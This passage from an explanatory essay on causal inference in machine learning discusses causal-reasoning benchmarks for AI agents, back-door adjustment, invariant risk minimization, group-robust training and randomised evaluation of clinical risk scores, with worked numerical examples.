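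A stronger reply is that text differs from ordinary observational data because it includes reports of interventions. Scientific papers report randomised trials, and people on repair forums describe changing one part at a time until the machine works. The causal hierarchy theorem limits what anyone can infer from correlations among the variables themselves, but a model can learn about an intervention by reading a sentence that reports the result of an experiment.

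A language model might also learn how to experiment. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (2023), Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to imitate an expert who first tested which variables mattered and then used what she had found. The agents never chose an action during training, but once they could act, they ran their own experiments and used causal links that had never appeared in the training data. This expert recorded how she found things out, so nothing was hidden for the imitators to misread, unlike with the expert who already knew which box held the prize.

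The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. A model that recites is good enough for questions people have already answered, whether or not we call that causal reasoning. For a new drug or a broken production line, the model needs to carry out the right procedure on unfamiliar variables. Lampinen and colleagues showed that passive training can teach such a procedure, but they did not show that ordinary language models have learned one reliably.

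### What a robust agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt (2024) prove in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent making good decisions under a large enough set of distribution shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment.

The theorem assumes that the agent is told what has changed, for instance that a variable now has a fixed value, and that it then does nearly as well as the best possible policy under every such intervention on the environment and under random mixtures of them. It also assumes that the agent's decision affects its payoff but not the other variables on which the payoff depends, and that no single decision is best in all situations. The result holds for almost all environments, with exceptions only for coincidental combinations of probabilities.

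The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices. Suppose an agent earns a point for carrying an umbrella on a wet day or leaving it at home on a dry one. We tell it that the barometer needle is glued at "low", and that a machine will also force rain with probability q. If p is the chance of rain without the machine, the agent should take the umbrella when

q + (1 − q) × p > 0.5

If the agent switches from leaving the umbrella to taking it at q = 27.5 percent, then p must be about 31 percent, which is P(rain | do(needle low)) from the diary example. An agent that thought the needle caused rain would use 75 percent and take the umbrella even without the machine. An observer who asks about enough interventions can work out the whole causal graph for the variables that matter to the payoff. If the agent's decisions are only nearly optimal, the recovered model is approximate.

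So an agent that relies on correlates can't be robust in this sense. But the theorem doesn't show that today's language models have causal models, because nobody has shown that they meet its demanding standard of robustness. It also doesn't show how an agent could acquire a causal model, and its premise about decisions excludes much of medicine, where a treatment affects the outcome by changing the patient's condition.

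### Agents that investigate and recommend

Recent benchmarks test whether agents can find causes and act on them. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) put 12 models in charge of simulated production systems, such as greenhouses and data centres, whose output had dropped. An agent could choose among about 25 controls and run 15 experiments before recommending a fix. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so prior knowledge of greenhouses was little help. A fix passed if it achieved at least 90 percent of the best possible improvement.

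The systems differed in what made the correlations misleading. The table shows how often three leading models found a fix that passed.

| What misleads the agent | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounding makes a correlate look like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| Confounding reverses the apparent direction of an effect | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| The records include only selected cases | 58% | 56% | 50% |
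| Two separate causes each explain part of the loss | 2% | 6% | 0% |
| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | 0% | 6% | 0% |

The GPT figures come from only six systems of each type, run three times, so small differences mean little. But the failures in the last two rows are clear. In a hospital, an agent that missed the subgroup could recommend a treatment that harms some patients.

Overall, Astra found a working fix 53 percent of the time, and 43 percent of the time it both found a fix and explained the causes correctly. The weakest models never did both. A simple script that ranked the controls by their correlation with output and then tested them found a fix 51 percent of the time. Correlations were a good way to choose what to test, even in systems designed to make them misleading, because the script ran an experiment before acting on them.

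Agents that ran a working fix during their experiments recommended it 95 percent of the time, so most of the agents that failed had never run one. Opus often failed to test the right control in the helpful direction. The GPT models usually tested it in that direction, but then missed the right dose or a second control.

*Causal Discovery Bench* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) also identifies the choice of experiments as the main problem. It asked 13 models to find the direct causes of an outcome among variables with meaningless names. In 94.5 percent of the errors whose source the researchers could identify, the model had reached its conclusion before collecting enough evidence. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found exactly the right causes in 14 of 15 cases when the researchers supplied experiments that changed one variable and held the others fixed, and in 9 of 15 when the experiments let the other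 variables respond.

In a study of how budget affected performance, agents chose to hold the other variables fixed only at the largest budget, and then in only 15 percent of attempts. This is less serious than it sounds, because the experiments were randomised, which already removes confounding. The agents' mistake was to confuse direct causes with indirect ones. If a drug prevents strokes only by lowering blood pressure, it is an indirect cause of the benefit, but a doctor should still prescribe it.

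Confounding is a greater danger when an agent has only records to work with. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests this with invented stories and matching data. In one story, farmers irrigate when they receive a subsidy and their subsoil lets water through. Irrigation increases erosion, but permeable soil erodes less, and the data don't include permeability. An agent that compares irrigated and unirrigated fields will underestimate how much erosion irrigation causes, even if it adjusts for the recorded variables.

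Some questions in the benchmark can't be answered from the data, and the agent should decline to answer them. On a set of tasks with clear right and wrong answers, including these, GPT-6 Astra scored 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.8 81 percent and Qwen 3.6 35B 67 percent. The strongest model can therefore often recognise the limits of data when a question draws attention to them, but an ordinary user who asks whether irrigation is safe may not provide that hint.

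None of these scores measures how often agents adjust for confounders in practice. That rate is hard to measure because researchers seldom know the true effect in real data. *CausalReasoningBenchmark* (Sawarni, 2026) uses real datasets and grades the research design separately from the calculation. The difficulty was mainly in the details of the design. An agent may know that it should adjust for confounders and do the arithmetic correctly, but still adjust for the wrong variable, such as who got hired in the coding and interviewing example.

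## Ways to tell causes from correlates

An analyst who adjusts for the wrong variable has misunderstood how the data arose, and more of the same data won't correct that. The remedies all add something the records lack, whether an intervention, an assumption about what causes what, data from other places or an expert's knowledge of the subject.

### Randomised trials and natural experiments

In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatment at random, so the difference in average outcomes between treated and untreated patients estimates the treatment's effect, even if the researchers don't know what the confounders are. According to van Geloven and colleagues, purely predictive methods can estimate a patient's risk under each treatment only from randomised trial data.

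Trials are often small, and many kinds of patients don't qualify for them. Suppose 1,000 patients join a trial, and 70 percent recover with the drug compared with 60 percent without it. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference is about 4 to 16 percentage points, so the drug almost certainly works on average. In a subgroup of 100 patients with the same recovery rates, the interval is about −9 to 29 points, so the trial can't show whether the drug helps or harms that subgroup.

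In a natural experiment, a law or lottery assigns people to groups. The analyst has to argue that the law or lottery affected the outcome only through the variable of interest. The American disability benefit reform may not meet this condition, since it probably also caused some 18-year-olds to lose their medical cover.

### The back-door formula

Without an intervention, analysts need assumptions about what causes what. Suppose doctors prescribe a drug mainly to severely ill patients, and the hospital's records show these recoveries:

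| | Drug | No drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mild illness | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| Severe illness | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| All patients | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Patients who take the drug recover more often in both rows but less often overall. The reason is the path drug ← severity → recovery. This is a back-door path, meaning one that begins with an arrow into the treatment. If a set of variables Z blocks every back-door path between X and Y, and contains no effects of X, then

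P(Y | do(X = x)) = Σ P(Y | X = x, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

where the sum runs over the values z. Half of all patients are severely ill, so

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.50 × 0.5 = 70%

P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.80 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 0.5 = 60%

The drug therefore raises recovery by 10 points, although the overall rates suggest that it lowers it by 14.

If the records left out severity, an analyst would see only the bottom row and might advise the hospital to stop using a drug that works. Feuerriegel, Frauen and colleagues (2024) warn in *Causal machine learning for predicting treatment outcomes* that an unmeasured confounder can reverse the sign of an estimated effect in this way.

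The adjusted estimate can be wrong too. Suppose the drug does nothing for severely ill patients, but 350 of the 500 are robust and recover 60 percent of the time, while the other 150 are frail and recover 20 percent of the time. Doctors give the drug to 300 robust patients and 100 frail ones, and 200 of these 400 recover. Of the 50 robust and 50 frail patients who don't get the drug, 40 recover. These are the numbers in the table, so we can't tell from the table whether the drug works or doctors gave it more often to robust patients.

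An analyst can still ask how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the result. In this case, doctors would have to prescribe the drug to 86 percent of robust patients and 67 percent of frail ones, and frailty would have to cut the recovery rate by two thirds. Someone who knows the hospital may be able to say whether that is plausible.

The formula excludes variables that X affects because adjusting for them can hide part of X's effect, as in the British study of smoking and COVID-19. Feuerriegel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts how stopping smoking would change a patient's risk of diabetes while holding his body mass index fixed.

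### Predictions for each treatment

Estimates of a patient's risk with and without a treatment are what van Geloven and colleagues call predictions under interventions. Treatment-effect models estimate the difference between the two, either for a whole population (the average treatment effect, or ATE) or for people with characteristics x (the conditional average treatment effect, or CATE). The CATE is the benefit(x) from the discussion of risk scores, and the ATE is its average over everyone:

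ATE = E[Y | do(treat)] − E[Y | do(not treat)]

A simple way to estimate the CATE is to train one model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, then subtract the second model's prediction for a new patient from the first's. Another approach works well for the ATE and gives more weight to patients whose treatment was unusual. In the hospital's records, 20 percent of mildly ill patients took the drug, so each one who took it counts as five patients. Each severely ill patient who took it counts as 1.25, because 80 percent of that group did. The weighted number of recoveries is 90 × 5 + 200 × 1.25 = 700 out of 1,000, the same 70 percent as before.

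Feuerriegel and colleagues list three standard assumptions behind such estimates:

- Unconfoundedness: the data include every confounder.
- Positivity: every kind of patient had some chance of receiving the treatment and some chance of not receiving it. The pneumonia records fail this test if the question is whether to treat people with asthma at home, because everyone in them was in hospital.
- No interference: treating one patient doesn't change another's outcome, as a vaccine might. The treatment must also mean the same thing for everyone.

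Randomisation guarantees that, among the people in the trial, treatment doesn't depend on other factors that affect the outcome (unconfoundedness) and everyone has some chance of receiving each treatment (positivity). Researchers using ordinary records have to collect data on the confounders, some of which change over time, and on the dates when patients started and stopped treatment.

More powerful models help with only part of this problem. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) tested TabPFN, a pre-trained model for tables of data, on the prediction steps used to estimate causal effects. In simulations, it had practical advantages over conventional methods, but no model can adjust for frailty if nobody recorded it.

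Treatment-effect models are also hard to check, because nobody sees the same patient both with and without the treatment. Researchers with trial data can group the patients by predicted benefit and compare treated with untreated patients in each group. If the model predicts a gain of 12 points for a large enough group and the trial shows a gain of 2, the model is probably wrong.

### Causal discovery

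The back-door formula needs a causal graph, which normally comes from experts. Causal discovery algorithms estimate it from data. The PC algorithm starts by linking every pair of variables, then removes the link between two of them if they are independent given some set of the others. It then uses colliders to find the direction of some arrows. It assumes faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and even then it can only narrow the possibilities to a set of Markov equivalent graphs. A related algorithm, FCI, allows hidden common causes but leaves more of the graph undecided. Invariant causal prediction instead uses data from several places and searches for features that predict the outcome the same way in all of them.

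*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) tested three algorithms for finding causes on real data about subjects such as health and employment. The PC algorithm reported causes of the outcome in 4 of 14 tasks, FCI in 1 of 14, and invariant causal prediction in 1 of 6. One of the causes of unemployment that the PC algorithm reported was the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year, which is more plausibly a result of being unemployed. On this evidence, the algorithms can suggest hypotheses but are a poor basis for policy.

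### Learning from several environments

Data from several places can also help prevent shortcuts. In the coloured-digit task described earlier, colour matched the label 90 percent of the time in one part of the training data and 80 percent in the other, while the digit predicted the label 75 percent of the time in both. Pooling the two parts hides the change in how well colour predicts the label.

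*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposed a method, IRM, that keeps such parts separate and calls them environments. The model consists of a representation Φ, which extracts features from the input, and a classifier w, which turns them into an answer. If Rₑ is the average error in environment e, the aim is to

minimise Σ Rₑ(w, Φ), where w is the best classifier for Φ in every environment

A representation of colour alone violates the condition, because the right level of confidence is 90 percent in one environment and 80 percent in the other. A representation of shape satisfies it. The condition is hard to enforce exactly, so the practical version, IRMv1, adds a penalty:

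minimise Σ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ × (slope of Rₑ(w × Φ) in w, at w = 1)²]

Here Φ produces the prediction itself, and w only rescales it. The slope is zero when no rescaling would reduce the error in that environment. On the coloured digits, IRM did worse than plain training in the training environments but better in the test environment, as intended.

*Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) then reversed the roles, making colour the stable feature and shape the unstable one. IRMv1 failed more clearly in this version, which suggests that its original success did not come entirely from detecting the stable feature.

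Elan Rosenfeld and colleagues found more basic failures, showing that for linear models, IRM can select a predictor that uses shortcuts unless there are more environments than shortcut features. As an invented example, suppose each picture in the digit task also has a border whose colour matches the label 80 percent of the time in the first environment and 90 percent in the second. Suppose also that the two labels are equally common and that, for a given label, border colour and digit colour are independent.

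When border and digit colour agree, they are right 97.3 percent of the time in both environments. A model that follows them when they agree and guesses when they don't therefore satisfies IRM's condition. Its accuracy is 85 percent in both environments, compared with 75 percent for a model that uses shape, so IRM will select it. If each colour matched the label only 10 percent of the time in a new environment, the model's accuracy would fall to 10 percent. A third training environment where each colour matched the label 90 percent of the time would have exposed the problem, because colours that agree would be right 98.8 percent of the time there.

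### Group-robust training and last-layer retraining

If developers already know what the shortcut is, they can label it. In Waterbirds, the combinations of bird and background form four groups. Plain training minimises the average error over all the images, so the small groups hardly count. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, minimises the error of whichever group is doing worst:

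minimise over θ: max over g of E[error of model θ | group g]

In the paper that introduced Waterbirds, group DRO raised accuracy on the worst group from 60.0 to 76.9 percent. With a strong penalty on large weights, accuracy reached 84.6 percent. The penalty matters because a large network can memorise every training image, which leaves no training error in any group for group DRO to reduce.

Last-layer retraining is cheaper. Developers train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except its final layer, and fit that layer again on a small set with equal numbers from each group. If φ(x) is the frozen part's description of an image, the method will

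minimise over w: average error of w × φ(x) on the balanced set

Polina Kirichenko and colleagues introduced the method in 2022 and reported an accuracy of about 93 percent on the worst group in Waterbirds.

The earlier bird calculation shows why this can work. There, whenever background and shape disagreed, the prediction followed the background because it had the higher log-odds. In a balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time, so its log-odds are zero. The refitted layer therefore relies on shape alone and is 90 percent accurate in every group. Refitting works only if the frozen part of the network has learned to represent shape. In some of the simplicity-bias experiments, the networks seemed not to have learned the complex features at all, so a new final layer would not help.

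Both methods also need examples of the exceptions, but *Invariance Pair Guidance* (2025) notes that some groups may be missing from the training data. A more common obstacle is that nobody has identified the shortcut. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) observes that most methods require developers to know the correlated attribute in advance. It tested models that read both images and text, and the best scored 37.9 percent on a broader collection of spurious correlations.

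### The difficulty of beating plain training

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) presents a test suite called DomainBed and uses it to compare plain training with eight alternatives on seven image datasets. Each dataset contains several domains, such as photographs, cartoons and sketches. The researchers trained on all but one domain and tested on the one left out. They gave every method the same networks and the same number of attempts to find good settings, which meant training 45,900 networks.

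| Method | Average over all datasets | Coloured digits | Coloured digits, settings chosen on the test domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 67.0% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 51.8% | 70.2% |
| Group DRO, with domains as groups | 65.5% | 52.0% | 61.2% |

No method beat plain training's average by more than one point under any of the three ways the researchers chose settings. IRM did much better on the coloured digits only when they chose its settings using data from the test domain, which a developer normally wouldn't have. Choosing settings on the training domains favours models that use colour, because colour predicts well there.

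One response, from *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025), is that many popular benchmarks don't change the spurious correlations enough to harm the models that rely on them, so they don't test for that reliance. The sign of this is "accuracy on the line", meaning that models with higher accuracy on familiar data are also more accurate on the new data.

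In the bird calculation, if backgrounds match 92 percent of the time in a new place, the predictor that follows the background is right 92 percent of the time there, and the shape rule 90 percent. A benchmark built from that place would make the shortcut look harmless. The shape rule is more accurate only where backgrounds match less than 90 percent of the time.

Averages can also hide such cases. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that pooling different kinds of test example can produce "accuracy on the line", the pattern in which models that are more accurate on data like their training data are also more accurate on data from a different distribution.

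DomainBed therefore can't show that methods for avoiding shortcuts are useless. But a benchmark chosen because shortcuts fail on it can't show how often they fail in practice. Developers need to know what kind of change to expect. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) suggests that methods like group DRO are better suited to datasets such as Waterbirds, where a simple shortcut changes a lot, than to DomainBed, where the changes are typically subtle. Even in a favourable case, the gain can be small. In the paper's version of the coloured-digit task with 2,000 training examples, IRM scored 91.0 percent on the shifted data and plain training scored 90.0 percent.

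### Should a model use only causes?

If causal relationships are more stable than other correlations, a model that uses only the causes of an outcome should generalize better to new settings. Nastl and Hardt tested this on 16 prediction tasks, using published research to decide which features were causes. For diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causes, obesity as arguably a cause, and high blood pressure as an effect.

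In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causes, both on familiar data and in new domains. In seven tasks, the models that used only the clearest causes did little more than predict the most common answer every time. In all five tasks that included effects of the outcome, adding those effects to the causes improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and four similar methods did no better than ordinary models trained on the wider set of possible causes.

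The researchers may have misclassified some features, so they also tried 500 random subsets of the features for each task. These almost never beat the full set. The exception was predicting whether students answer questions correctly, where leaving out the skill being tested improved the predictions. That skill is clearly a cause, so this exception doesn't support the case for causal features.

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, re-examined three of the tasks with the largest gaps. Many of the features classed as causes, including place of birth and race in a task about income, had the least stable relationships with the outcome, while many of the other features had stable ones. The researchers suggest that the classification was wrong or that there were unmeasured confounders. In their simulation, a model with only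 the cause did better when the other features' relationship with the outcome reversed, and worse when it stayed the same.

The two sides largely agree about the theory. Nastl and Hardt say it is sound but its assumptions rarely hold in data like theirs. They also point out that real causal effects vary from place to place. Smaller classes, for example, may have improved teaching in Tennessee but had much less effect in California. A developer who wants accurate predictions and has no specific reason to expect a correlation to stop holding should therefore usually keep all the features.

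A few labelled examples from the new place can help with this choice. Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues (2026), in *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?*, study how to choose among candidate models that use different sets of features. For linear models, they prove that a developer can reliably pick the best candidate only if its advantage in the new place is larger than roughly

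log(number of candidates) / (number of labelled examples)

Ten times as many examples can reveal an advantage a tenth as large. Causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot, because large changes tend to produce large differences between the candidates.

These results all concern prediction, and they don't help anyone choose an intervention. *A Step Towards Inherently Interpretable Causal Machine Learning Models For Decision Support* (2026) accepts that spurious features can improve predictions, but warns that models which use them don't show what would happen if someone changed a feature. Diabetes can cause high blood pressure, so high blood pressure helps to predict diabetes, perhaps in every hospital in the world. On this account, lowering a patient's blood pressure won't cure her diabetes, though it may be good for her heart.

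### Models that experts can edit

Experts sometimes know which relationship in a model is wrong, and they can correct it if the model is a glass-box model, one whose workings they can read. In the 2015 pneumonia model, for instance, a doctor can flatten the curve for asthma.

Flattening the curve stops asthma from lowering the predicted risk, but it doesn't show how much treatment reduces the risk of death. A patient whose asthma had lowered her predicted risk to 9 percent would now have a predicted risk of 11 percent, the same as a similar patient without asthma. If 25 percent of patients like her would die if treated at home, both figures are far too low. A hospital might do better to leave the model unchanged and add a rule to always admit patients with asthma.

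If asthma is removed from the data but the records still show who uses an inhaler, a retrained model may wrongly learn that inhalers protect people from pneumonia. Editing the already trained model avoids this, although an expert should check whether the model's curve for inhaler use already contains part of the same mistake.

Editing also depends on someone noticing the problem. Doctors noticed the asthma pattern because it contradicted what they knew about lungs. If past treatment had only made a dangerous condition look half as dangerous as it is, the curve would still slope the right way, and experts might not notice the problem. Experts can also be wrong about a surprising curve and delete something true. Checking the treatment records before editing helps, as Lengerich and colleagues did for sodium and creatinine.

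Tools that explain opaque models cannot replace this knowledge. Van Geloven and colleagues warn that people can mistake measures of a feature's importance for causal effects, just as they do with the weights of simpler models.

### Testing the policy

An accurate score can lead to worse treatment, so a hospital also needs to measure what happens to patients when doctors use it. Researchers can sometimes find this out from an earlier trial's data before anyone changes their practice. Suppose an old trial at the invented radiotherapy clinic had assigned radiotherapy to a random half of its 1,000 patients. To evaluate a rule for who gets radiotherapy, a researcher would look only at the patients whose random assignment matched the rule.

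| Rule | Matching patients | Survival |
|---|---|---|
| Treat slow tumours only | 250 slow, treated (70%) and 250 fast, untreated (20%) | 45% |
| Treat fast tumours only | 250 slow, untreated (70%) and 250 fast, treated (40%) | 55% |

The comparison shows that the first rule is harmful, even though the score's AUC would rise after the clinic adopted the rule. But the comparison assumes that doctors would follow the rule exactly, and that today's patients and treatments resemble those in the trial.

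van Geloven and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers ultimately test a model in a randomised trial, for instance by having some hospitals use it while others continue as before. Randomising whole hospitals avoids a problem with randomising patients, which is that a doctor who sees scores for half her patients may start to treat the other half differently.

Such trials need many patients, because people in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients per hospital and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the number of patients needed grows by a factor of

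1 + (m − 1) × ρ

If a trial randomises 20 hospitals with 100 patients each, and the correlation between outcomes of patients in the same hospital is only 0.02, the variance of the estimated effect is 2.98 times what it would be if patients were randomised individually. The 2,000 patients then provide about as much information as 671 individually randomised patients.

Conditions may also change after the trial ends, so where it is ethical, an organisation can keep a small random group of cases in which people decide without the score, and compare outcomes for as long as the score is in use. A police force could assign a few patrols at random for the same purpose. The force would also learn how much crime officers find in places the software would not have chosen. Reweighting the old records can't provide this information for places that officers never visit.
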